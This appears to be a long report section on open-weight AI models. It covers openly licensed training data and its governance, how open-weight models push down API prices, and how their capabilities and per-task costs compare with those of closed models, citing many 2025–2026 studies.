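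Older books don't replace web data. Talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, learned only from text published before 1931. For comparison, talkie-lm also offers *talkie-web-13b-base*, an otherwise identical model trained on the same amount of text from FineWeb. *Introducing talkie* reports that models trained on the old text do dramatically worse at programming than models trained on web data, though the old-text models improve slowly with scale.

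### Later training runs

*Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduced TinyComma, the next model trained entirely on the Common Pile. It has 1.8 billion weights, fewer than the Comma models, and performed well for its size but worse than they did. More ambitious projects have combined open text with text generated by other models.

*MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) combines permissively licensed text with model-written exercises and some government pages that carry no explicit licence. In controlled tests with models of up to 1.7 billion weights, the dataset beat Common Corpus and the Comma data and came close to the best web datasets. For *It's All Training* (2026), researchers led by the French company PleIAs turned 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. Their model with about 600 million weights scored 4.7 points below Qwen's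 model of the same size on multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points below it on open-ended ones, but it did much worse on tests where broad knowledge of the web helps.

The strongest scores come from Denmark, where Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (*Mimir*, 2026) trained a model of 1.78 billion weights on data that met their rules on permission, including exercises made from the Common Pile. Training the first version took just under three weeks on eight GPUs. An improved version averaged 77.8 on English tests, against 77.1 for a Qwen model five times its size. But about a sixth of the first version's training text came from collections of benchmark-style questions, so the average probably overstates Mimir's ability. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Mimir scored 67.4 and the Qwen model 79.5.

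Mimir's makers used Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, to write and check many of the exercises, and the PleIAs team trained its generators on answers from a frontier model. Kandpal and colleagues had excluded all such text because it is unclear whether anyone can put an open licence on the output of a model trained on unlicensed work. The Mimir and PleIAs projects reduce the need for a vast collection of web text, but they still rely on models from companies that had such a collection.

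### What shared text does not supply

Much of what developers now use to improve models is not on the public web. Open substitutes exist for most of it, though their quality varies.

The largest gap in shared datasets is records of real use. WildChat, an open dataset, contains a million exchanges between users and ChatGPT, and over 30 percent of the requests are for creative writing such as stories or role-play. A start-up can use it to learn what people ask for, but not how they react to the start-up's own product. A fixed collection also soon goes out of date.

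Open feedback data is easier to find. The Common Pile includes HelpSteer, a set of human ratings of model answers, and Open Assistant, for which volunteers wrote and ranked conversations. Most of this feedback is general, and much less comes from doctors or lawyers, whose time is expensive. Larger instruction datasets also need checking. When Schneider-Kamp and colleagues had Gemma review about a million conversations in one popular collection, it kept 46 percent unchanged, rewrote another 46 percent and discarded the rest. EleutherAI wants more openly licensed data of this kind, partly to make the Comma models more useful.

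The open versions of specialised business data are mostly documents that companies or agencies had to publish. Common Corpus has a financial collection of more than 23 billion tokens, with reports in several languages. A model trained on it could learn how insurers describe their reserves to investors, but the collection contains few of the claims files that insurers use to decide what to pay.

Agents are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Developers train them in simulated environments where a program can check whether they succeeded. Open datasets such as xLAM and ToolACE contain examples of models using tools, but Mimir's makers found that these came in incompatible formats and that some were missing the result of an action. Such examples are also less useful than an environment, where a model can try something new and get a score. Some environments are open, such as ALFWorld,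 which simulates household chores in text, but it is far simpler than a hospital's billing system. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, an essay in a newsletter on AI research, argues that companies can hide the complex environments behind recent progress much more easily than a chatbot's answers, which competitors could collect and train on. If so, open developers will find it increasingly hard to keep up by sharing more text.

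### Who governs shared data

Many of these missing records are confidential, so their owners will never post them publicly but may still share them under tighter rules. The main arrangements for sharing them differ in who makes decisions, who bears the cost and who can be excluded.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who pays | Who may be excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive licence | The copyright owner, once, when publishing | Whoever builds and hosts the dataset, often with grants | Nobody |
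| Share-alike licence | The copyright owner, once, when publishing | Whoever builds and hosts the dataset, often with grants | Anyone unwilling to publish adaptations on the same terms |
| Data trust | Trustees with a legal duty to the people they act for | Funders, or users through access fees | Applicants whose purpose the trustees reject |
| Membership commons | The members, under rules they have agreed | The members, in money or data | Non-members |

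A permissive licence lets people use data without asking or negotiating, which suits small companies, but the people who supplied the data lose control of it. A share-alike licence, such as Wikipedia's, is meant to keep improvements in common hands, but it is unclear whether a model counts as an adaptation of the text it learned from. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) found no settled answer for medical articles under share-alike and other restrictive terms. The project kept the model trained on all the articles private and released one whose final training used only permissively licensed articles, so a condition meant to encourage sharing reduced it in this case. Leaving out share-alike material also narrows a dataset. KL3M, which leaves it out, consists almost entirely of government documents.

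A data trust suits records that could harm people if leaked. UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data from half a million volunteers, works in a similar way. Researchers apply for access, explain their purpose and pay a fee. Trustees can refuse a company that wants to use the data to set insurance premiums, and they can revise the rules as technology changes. But their caution slows access, and a start-up may run out of money while it waits.

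In a membership commons, the contributors run the shared dataset themselves. Fifty small insurers, for example, could combine their claims records and train a fraud detector that none of them could build alone. Each has a reason to contribute because only members benefit. But the same rule could create another barrier to entry if the members refuse to admit a new competitor.

Owners can also make narrower agreements. Two Danish institutions let Mimir's developers use encyclopedia articles and book reviews that they are not allowed to publish. The public gets a model trained on this material but not the material itself.

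### Do the largest companies gain most?

Critics of open data object that libraries, volunteers and public bodies end up subsidising the firms they hoped to challenge, because a company with 100,000 GPUs can do more with free data than a company with eight. Their economic reasoning is sound. When one ingredient of a product becomes free, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the ingredients that are still scarce, which in AI include chips and access to customers.

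The objection is weaker for web text than for private records, because a large developer with its own crawler could build a similar web dataset itself. The shared dataset saves it, at most, the cost of that work. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the GPU time that went into testing FineWeb would cost $160,000. Google could easily afford that but a small research group might not, so withdrawing FineWeb would hurt the small group more. If a hospital published its patient records, however, a large company would gain data it couldn't have collected itself, and it would have the most computing power to exploit it.

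Large users' crawlers also take up server capacity, even though copying a dataset doesn't deplete it. Langlais and colleagues note that even projects devoted to free knowledge have had to put up defences against AI crawlers, which make their sites worse for readers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has partly addressed this with a paid service for companies that want its content quickly and in bulk, so the heaviest users help pay for delivery while the text stays free.

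Others would put conditions in the licence, such as charging companies above a certain size or requiring anyone who trains on the data to publish the model. Common Corpus endorses reciprocity as a good practice but doesn't make it a legal duty. Licence conditions are binding only if training requires the owner's permission. If courts decide that it doesn't, a large company can ignore the licence and train on any copy it has lawfully obtained. The conditions might then restrain mainly the open developers who choose to respect them. Such conditions would also disqualify the text from the Common Pile, which accepts only material that anyone may use for any purpose.

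A company has to sign a contract to get data that has never been public. The fifty insurers could therefore let a large developer train on their pooled claims in exchange for the resulting model's weights, and refuse access to any company that wouldn't agree.

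## How downloadable models push down the price of using AI

Unlike a closed developer, a developer that publishes its model's weights loses control over what people pay to use the model, because it has to compete with other companies that sell access to the same model.

### Competition to host the same model

OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one interface. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found 16 inference providers there selling DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, but only OpenAI and Microsoft selling GPT-5. Several cloud services sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it.

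Hosts of an open-weight model have no training costs to recover, so competition can push the price towards the cost of running the model, mostly chips and electricity. At one point in 2026, DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million output tokens for its V4 Flash model. Doubleword, a rival host, offered the same model for $0.18 in its price list, *DeepSeek V4 Flash*.

The price doesn't always get that low. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) counted 90 inference providers on OpenRouter by December 2025, up from 27 a year earlier. But 137 open-weight models had only one host, and 14 had ten or more. Even when several hosts sold the same model, their prices often differed widely, partly because faster hosts charged more.

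The same study estimated how customers respond to these differences. When a host cut its price by 1 percent, its sales of that model rose by about 1.1 percent, a price elasticity of -1.11. That is a weak response for identical weights. A seller facing a constant elasticity of size *ε* and a cost of *c* per token makes the most profit at a price of

$$p = c \cdot \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon - 1}$$

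which would be about ten times its cost if *ε* is 1.11. The estimate relies on day-to-day price changes, however, and customers probably respond more over several months. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for many users, partly by price, so some of the response comes from an algorithm. And because the estimate compares hosts of the same open-weight model, it says nothing about how many customers would leave a closed model for a cheaper open one.

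### How a closed model's price can fall when few customers leave

Suppose the only AI model available is closed, and 100 customers would each pay up to $10 a month for a million tokens. Its developer charges $10 and spends $1 serving each customer, so it makes $9 on each. Then several hosts begin selling a million tokens from an open-weight model for $0.50. Ninety customers would pay $3 more for the closed model than for the open one, because it is better or because switching would be a nuisance. The other ten would pay $1 more.

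The developer can now charge at most $3.50 to keep the 90 customers, or $1.50 to keep all 100. The higher price is more profitable, since 90 customers at a margin of $2.50 bring in $225, while 100 customers at a margin of $0.50 bring in $50. At $3.50, only a tenth of the customers leave, but the rest pay 65 percent less than before, and the developer's profit drops from $900 to $225. If the hosts then cut their price to $0.20, the developer has to charge 30 cents less or make its model worth 30 cents more.

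*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a research survey, also argues that, in the real market, open-weight models limit what closed developers can charge even when users don't switch. But the limit is looser for some customers. *How should AI be priced?* (2026), an article from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes a model in which users who gain little from AI choose the cheap open option and those who gain most stay with the premium closed one. The closed developer's best response is to cut prices for the users in between. A law firm that needs the strongest model might therefore get no discount.

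The limited price records available fit that prediction. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compiled 62 API prices from 2020 to 2026 and found that prices halved about every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced models. Flagship prices showed almost no trend. But Du sorted the models largely by price, so a top model that became cheap would have left the flagship class, which makes flagship prices look more stable than they were.

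Du also found that prices began falling faster around May 2024, when DeepSeek released its open-weight model DeepSeek-V2 at $0.14 per million input tokens. OpenAI released GPT-4o the same month at $5, down from $30 for the original GPT-4, so we can't tell from the timing how much of the change came from DeepSeek-V2.

Closed developers seldom cut the price of a model they already sell. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, prices changed in 10.5 percent of weeks for open-weight models and 0.9 percent for closed ones. Closed developers compete mainly by offering a better model for the old price or adding a small, cheap one. Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as its predecessor, and OpenAI added GPT-4o mini at $0.15 per million input tokens.

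Demirer and colleagues estimate that the lowest price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. But customers kept moving to better models, and the average price they paid on OpenRouter stayed at roughly $1 per million input tokens through 2025. Mozilla reported a 50-fold fall, from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens, according to Business Standard (2026). The two estimates aren't directly comparable because the first follows the cheapest input price on OpenRouter, while Mozilla combines input and output prices.

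Mozilla gives open-weight models much of the credit for the decline in prices. Some of the decline would have happened anyway, because engineers found cheaper ways to run models and closed developers also compete with one another. The main effect of open weights is probably that more of the savings reach customers, since a closed developer with no close competitor could have kept them as profit.

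### The remaining price gap

Closed models still cost far more than open-weight ones of similar measured ability. Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 models using Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several tests. In a regression that controlled for index score and other features, open-weight models were about 86.5 percent cheaper than closed ones. Other versions of the calculation gave discounts of 85 to 91 percent. In the later version of the study, in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis round the discount to 90 percent.

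Open-weight models can hold down the prices of closed ones even when a gap this large remains. In the example above, the closed model lost most of its margin and still cost seven times as much as the open one. But the gap does mean that customers are paying for something the index doesn't measure, or paying more than they need to.

Nagle and Yue collected daily prices and usage for each model on OpenRouter from May to September 2025, a sample they estimated at just under 1 percent of the market for model APIs. Closed models processed 80 percent of the tokens and brought in more than 95 percent of the revenue. The study's headline figure is that closed models cost six times as much as open-weight models, although its average prices for that summer, $1.86 and $0.23 per million tokens, differ by a factor of eight. Open-weight models got 63 to 88 percent less use than closed models with similar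 prices and test scores.

A closed model is "dominated" if, in the same week, an open-weight model scores higher on a benchmark and costs less. For example, Qwen 235B beat GPT-4.1 on tests of programming and graduate-level science, and cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1. Yet GPT-4.1 had far more users.

The researchers then simulated everyone who used a dominated model switching to a replacement. They repeated the calculation with four benchmarks and three ways of choosing the replacement: the best performer, the cheapest, or the best value. Spending fell by 57 to 80 percent, with a median of 70.6 percent, and average benchmark scores rose by about 14 percent. They applied the median reduction to an estimated $35.1 billion in API spending across the whole market in 2025, which gives savings of $24.8 billion a year. Other estimates of market size and the savings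 rate produced totals from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

### What could shrink the $24.8 billion

An open-weight model that beats a closed model on a benchmark may not be better for a particular job. A company that answers customers' emails may care less about how well a model answers graduate physics questions than about its tone or how often it invents a refund policy. If closed models are better at such things, customers who stay with them get something for at least part of the extra money they pay.

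The estimate doesn't deduct the cost of switching models, as Eastwood points out in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, an article for MIT Sloan. Companies tune their instructions to one model and have to retest everything if they replace it. Moving from GPT-4.1 to Qwen would save $1.82 per million tokens, so a company using 100 million tokens a month would save $182, barely enough to pay an engineer for a morning. At 10 billion tokens, it would save $18,200 a month, which makes the effort look much more worthwhile. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

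The value of trust in a supplier is harder to estimate. A bank may want a supplier that it can sue, or one that its regulator already knows. Nagle and Yue also met people who mistakenly thought that foreign operatives could read their queries to a Chinese model running on their own servers. With better information, buyers could recover the savings they lose to such mistakes, but not those a bank gives up to meet its legal requirements.

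The extrapolation adds uncertainty. Nagle and Yue estimated the size of the market by taking a survey figure of $8.6 billion for the first half of 2025 and assuming exponential growth. They also assumed that the rest of the market resembled OpenRouter and that prices would stay the same after a mass switch. But hosts would need many more chips, and closed developers would probably cut their prices to keep customers. Most of the $24.8 billion would also be a transfer from closed developers to their customers, not new wealth. Nagle, who is chief economist at the Linux Foundation, and Yue describe the sum as the implicit value customers place on everything the data leaves out, which seems a better reading than treating it as waste.

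Their estimate of what open-weight models already save is much smaller, between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year. It is what users of open-weight models would pay if they had to buy the cheapest closed model of at least equal quality. The calculation keeps closed models' prices at their current level, so it leaves out how much open-weight models hold those prices down.

In the earlier example, this method would count only the ten customers who left. If they returned to the closed model at $3.50, they would each pay $3 more, or $30 in total. Without the open-weight model, though, all 100 customers would pay $10, and total spending would rise from $320 to $1,000. The benefit of open-weight models could therefore be much larger than the estimate, but nobody can observe what closed developers would have charged without them.

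### Open-weight models take the lead on OpenRouter

Nagle and Yue's usage figures went out of date within a year. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. DeepSeek also overtook Google in requests that month, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

Other counts point in the same direction. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, the investor Tunguz (2026) put the open-weight share of OpenRouter's tokens at 69.1 percent. Kitson (2026) reported in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that the share reached 56 percent in August on the AI Gateway, a similar service from the software company Vercel.

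| Period | Measure | Open-weight share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to September 2025 | OpenRouter revenue | 4% | Nagle and Yue |
| May to September 2025 | OpenRouter tokens | 21% | Nagle and Yue |
| December 2025 | OpenRouter tokens | 25% | Demirer and colleagues |
| Summer 2026 | OpenRouter tokens | 69% | Tunguz |
| August 2026 | Vercel tokens | 56% | Kitson |

Many published figures mix data from these dates. In July 2026 Mozilla said that open models had roughly one-third of real-world usage and 4 percent of revenue. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cited the same report for 20 percent of usage and 4 percent of revenue. The one-third figure corresponds to open models' share of OpenRouter tokens in late 2025, while the 20 and 4 percent figures match Nagle and Yue's results from mid-2025.

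Estimates of the open-weight share differ even for the same months. Demirer and colleagues show it peaking at 45 percent in August 2025, while Nagle and Yue never found more than about 30 percent that summer. The two teams cleaned OpenRouter's data separately, and differences in how they treated free models may explain part of the gap.

Shares of tokens and revenue also differ for a simple reason. If open-weight models have a share *s* of tokens and cost a fraction *q* of the closed price, their share of revenue is

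$$\frac{sq}{sq + 1 - s}$$

With Nagle and Yue's values of 0.207 for *s* and 0.157 for *q*, downloadable models' share of revenue is 3.9 percent. If the price gap had stayed the same, a token share of 69 percent would give them about 26 percent of revenue. Much of that would go to hosts, so the figure doesn't measure what the models' developers earn.

Token counts also give more weight to models that people use for long automated jobs. A coding agent may read the same files dozens of times, while a lawyer's single question uses a few hundred tokens and may be worth more to her. In June 2026, open-weight models led OpenRouter in tokens but not yet in requests. A single model can also shift the totals. In early December, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 77.8 trillion tokens in a week, about six times as many as the next model in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*.

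OpenRouter is a poor sample of the market. People use it because they want to switch models easily, so they are probably more willing than most to try open ones. In 2025, about half its recent traffic was for programming. Its data leave out ChatGPT subscriptions and large companies' direct contracts with closed developers, as well as open-weight models that companies run themselves. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) says the large cloud companies don't publish separate figures for open-weight models, and he calls existing measurements of their adoption "incredibly imprecise".

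Taboga (2026), an economist at the Bank of Italy, finds in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025 to 23 percent in July 2026. The figures are good evidence that developers who can switch easily have moved towards open-weight models, but weak evidence about hospitals or banks. They don't show closed developers losing business, because the weekly volume of these closed models rose from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens over the same period.

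### DeepSeek raises its prices

Prices for open-weight models can also go up. In August 2026 DeepSeek introduced peak and off-peak rates, with the off-peak rate at half the peak one. According to *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026), the price of a million output tokens at peak hours rose from $0.28 to $1.32 for V4 Flash and from $0.87 to $3.96 for V4 Pro. The same number of output tokens from Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $50.

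Some charges rose even more. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) reported that the peak price of cached input for V4 Pro rose 1,100 percent, from 0.025 to 0.3 yuan per million tokens. Cached input is text the model has recently processed and can reuse. Coding agents send a lot of it, so output prices alone understate how much their costs rose.

Part of the increase for V4 Pro reversed an earlier discount. The technology site devtake reports that the model's output price was $3.48 before a promotion cut it to $0.87, which DeepSeek then made the regular price. The new peak rate was about 14 percent above the original $3.48, and the off-peak rate of $1.98 was well below it.

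DeepSeek said it wanted to allocate resources more reasonably, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Warns of 'Significant' Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* linked the increase to a shortage of computing power. An increase for that reason is consistent with competition among hosts, which pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Publishing weights doesn't increase the supply of chips, so if chips become scarce, that cost rises for every host.

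Customers could still look for another host, at least for older versions. After the price rise, the reseller APIYI offered an April version of V4 Flash through BytePlus, a competing host. According to APIYI's *DeepSeek Peak-Tier Pricing Is Now Live, Plus Two BytePlus-Relayed Legacy Snapshots* (2026), this version cost less than DeepSeek's own service for input and output but more for cached text, so a coding agent might have saved little or nothing.

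The new V4 Pro was different because DeepSeek released it through its API first. On 12 August, the programmer Willison (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* that he expected the weights to follow but couldn't confirm it. Until a model's weights are published, its developer controls the price just as a closed developer does, although older open-weight models still limit what customers will pay.

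The increase didn't reverse the wider fall in prices. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) compares a week in early January with one in mid-November and finds that the average price per paid token dropped by 83 percent. Spending still rose 7.6-fold because people used 44 times as many tokens. Part of the drop in average price came from customers choosing cheaper models, so the 83 percent figure overstates how much individual models' prices fell.

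### Investors' reactions to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Share prices offer some evidence of which companies investors expected to earn less because of open-weight models. Taboga compared how the market reacted to two Chinese releases, DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 1.5 percent both times, but different companies lost the most.

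| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $2.19 | $15 |
| Price of a leading closed rival | $60 (o1-preview) | $50 (Fable 5) |
| Nvidia shares | -17.0% | -4.6% |
| Alphabet shares | -4.2% | -6.5% |
| Zhipu AI shares | not listed in the comparison | -35.1% |
| MiniMax shares | not listed in the comparison | -17.1% |

R1 was cheap to use, and DeepSeek reported unusually low training costs. Investors seem to have concluded that AI companies would need fewer chips, which hurt Nvidia most. Kimi K3's price was closer to that of the best closed models. Although it used more tokens per task, running Artificial Analysis's full set of tests cost $2,437, compared with $3,443 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 for Fable 5. Its release mattered mainly because it gave customers another strong supplier.

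Zhipu and MiniMax lost the most in July. Both are Chinese developers of open-weight models, and both depended on selling models much like Moonshot's. Alibaba and Tencent, which also release open-weight models but have large businesses elsewhere, lost about 1 percent. Contracts that let traders bet on future share prices fell by 1.8 percent for Anthropic and 5.0 percent for OpenAI. In Taboga's interpretation, open-weight models, like free data, shift profits to companies that control what is still scarce, and they hurt companies that sell little besides a model the most.

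The share prices alone can't establish that. Both periods were during an earnings season, and the second also overlapped with a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga didn't try to separate these effects and doesn't treat the results as causal. Investors can also be wrong. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later, as cheaper models led people to use far more AI. And within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them.

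## How open models compare with proprietary platforms in use

A low price per token helps a small firm only if the model does the firm's work well enough and runs reliably. For much routine writing and programming, the best open-weight models are now close to the closed ones, but they are further behind on the hardest work. A firm that runs an open-weight model itself also takes on tasks that the developer of a closed model handles for its customers.

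### The open-closed lag

Researchers often express the difference in capability as a delay. The open-closed lag is the time the best open-weight model takes to match what the best closed model could do. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated it from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For any date *t*, he took the best open-weight score, *O(t)*, and looked up the first date *s* on which the best publicly available closed score, *C(s)*, was at least as high:

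$$\text{lag}(t) = t - \min\{s : C(s) \ge O(t)\}$$

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Figures from the day of a release therefore make open models look closer to proprietary ones than they usually are. Customers who want an American open-weight model are further behind, because the best one, Amazon's Ergo, had a lag of 177 days.

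Other estimates use different tests. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026) relied on a combined ranking called AI World, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) used a cybersecurity version of the Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Mozilla compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete.

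| Measure | Date | Open-closed lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| AI World ranking | November 2026 | 2 to 5 months | Reynolds |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Task length | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

Mozilla's estimate that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months is the easiest to relate to a firm's own work. It uses data from METR, a research organisation that times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For closed models, that length has doubled about every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks 2<sup>4.4/5.5</sup>, or 1.74, times as long as open models can.

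Claude Opus 4.6, the leading closed model in Mozilla's comparison, managed tasks of about 12 hours. Mozilla concludes that the choice of model matters mainly for jobs of 8 to 12 hours, since open and closed models can both do shorter jobs and neither can do longer ones. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so that range has probably moved up. A claim letter that takes a clerk 40 minutes is still far below it.

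Researchers disagree about whether open models' lag behind proprietary ones is shrinking. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker built on Artificial Analysis's main index, shows the lag falling from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 3.4 months for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June 2026. But *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found that the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. It put the lag at 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions.

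Private questions give a fairer test because developers can't train on them, deliberately or by scraping a page that contains the answers. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its Intelligence Index so that 60 percent of it relied on private questions or answers. The gap between the best closed model and the best open one widened from 3 points to 12. Part of that change must be due to the index's new test of scientific research, at which open-weight models are weak.

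The 12-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 46, understated the proprietary lead over models a firm could download that day, because Moonshot had not yet published Kimi's weights. The best models with published weights scored 32, less than Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, at 36. Mozilla's finding in September that the best open model was only three points behind came from an older version of the index.

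### Where closed models still lead

A single lag hides large differences between kinds of work. One closed lead is in professional knowledge work, such as preparing a financial report. On a benchmark of such tasks, GDPval-AA v2, Claude Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead of Kimi K3, according to Mozilla. Elo ratings come from chess and convert directly into the chance of winning a comparison:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-92/400}} \approx 0.63$$

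Judges would therefore rate Fable 5's work higher about 63 percent of the time. The judges are frontier models, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), so the result may partly reflect how those models score writing style. A firm whose customers would accept either model's work has little reason to pay much more for Fable 5.

The difference is bigger for long documents. In a test of finding several facts hidden in a million tokens of text, roughly 1,500 pages, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro found 41 percent. An insurer's file on a major fire could be that long. The start-up can reduce the problem by searching the file first and giving the model only the relevant pages, but then the answer depends on the search finding them.

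Scientific research is the weakest area for open models. On Terminal-Bench-Science, where agents carry out research tasks on a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent, Kimi K3.1 Pro 34 percent, and most open-weight models less than 10 percent.

Results in programming are less one-sided. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every closed model that Artificial Analysis tried on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks in a computer terminal. On FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether the maintainer of a real project would accept a model's changes, the best open-weight model scored 28 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46 percent. A start-up that needs small scripts could reasonably choose either kind of model, but one that needs changes to a large existing program has more reason to pay for a closed model.

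Much business work is easier than any of this. In *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026), Dheeraj Pandey, who runs the customer support software company DevRev, says that open-weight and frontier models achieve almost the same accuracy on DevRev's benchmark of office tasks. Companies like his save money when they can use cheap models, so he isn't neutral. But in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, who design tests for the most demanding professional work, also think many tasks don't justify the price of Fable 5.2.

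Some of the closed developers' advantage comes from the systems around the model. An agent needs a harness, the software that controls what information the model receives, which tools it can use and what it keeps in memory. Mozilla found that changing this software can affect performance more than replacing the model. Interconnects argues that a closed developer can design the model, harness and servers together, while the developer of an open-weight model has to make it work in many settings. A small firm that swaps only the model inside a product may therefore get worse results than it would expect from the benchmarks.

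### The cost of 2 billion tokens

Suppose the insurance start-up has grown and now uses 2 billion output tokens a month. Fable 5 would cost $100,000 a month at the $50 per million tokens listed on Anthropic's *Claude Fable* page. GLM-5.2 would cost $8,800 at Z.ai's price of $4.40 per million. Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2 would cost $80,000 at the $40 per million reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026).

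However, models differ in how much work they do with the same number of tokens. Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for those tokens. GLM-5.2 used 43,000 output tokens per task on the Intelligence Index, 37,000 of them for reasoning, while another open-weight model, MiniMax-M3, used 24,000. Two billion output tokens would cover about 46,500 such tasks with GLM-5.2 and 83,000 with MiniMax-M3, although GLM-5.2 performed better on them. Customers also pay for input, and output accounted for only about $0.19 of GLM-5.2's $0.46 cost per task.

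Cost per completed task is a better guide than token price, and it shows a smaller saving. DeepSWE is a software engineering test that runs all models in the same harness. According to 凤凰网, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 solved 69 percent of its tasks at an average cost of $3.99 each, and Fable 5 solved 70 percent at $13.41. Fable 5 cost 3.4 times as much per task, although its output tokens cost 11 times as much as GLM-5.2's.

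A firm should also count what it spends on failures. If a person has to repair each failed task at a cost of *F*, the open model remains cheaper overall as long as

$$F < \frac{c_{\text{closed}} - c_{\text{open}}}{p_{\text{closed}} - p_{\text{open}}}$$

where *c* is the cost per task and *p* the share of tasks that the model completes. With the DeepSWE results, the saving of $9.42 divided by a difference of one percentage point gives $942, so GLM-5.3 is the better buy unless repairs are very expensive. If the difference in success were 29 points, as between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench-Science, the same saving would be gone once a repair cost more than $32. A mistake that nobody notices, such as a wrong deadline in a claim letter, could cost far more than either amount.

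Comparing GLM with Fable also makes closed models look more expensive than they have to be. In October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol scored within 4 points of Claude Opus 5.5 on the Intelligence Index and cost $1.27 per task, compared with $10.04 for Opus. At its lowest effort setting, where it reasons less, Opus cost $0.98 and still scored 35. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page lists a cost of $26.54 and a time of 44 minutes per task, compared with a median of about 13 minutes for similarly priced models. A customer waiting for an answer may care more about the extra time than about the model's rank.

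Many firms use both open and proprietary models. If the start-up generated nine tenths of its output with GLM-5.2 and the hardest tenth with Fable 5, it would pay $7,920 plus $10,000, or $17,920 a month. That is 82 percent less than using Fable 5 for everything, though more than half of the bill would still go to Anthropic. This works only if the start-up can tell in advance which claims are hard.

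### Running a model on one's own server

The $8,800 is the cost of buying GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's API. A firm that runs a model itself pays for the server by the hour, even when nobody is using it:

$$\text{cost per token} = \frac{\text{hourly server cost}}{\text{tokens per hour at full load} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

Utilisation is the share of the server's capacity that the firm uses. In a hypothetical example, a server costs $20 an hour and can produce 18 million tokens in that time. A million tokens then cost $1.11 if the firm always uses the full capacity and $11.11 if it uses 10 percent. These figures are invented and don't describe GLM-5.2 or any particular machine.

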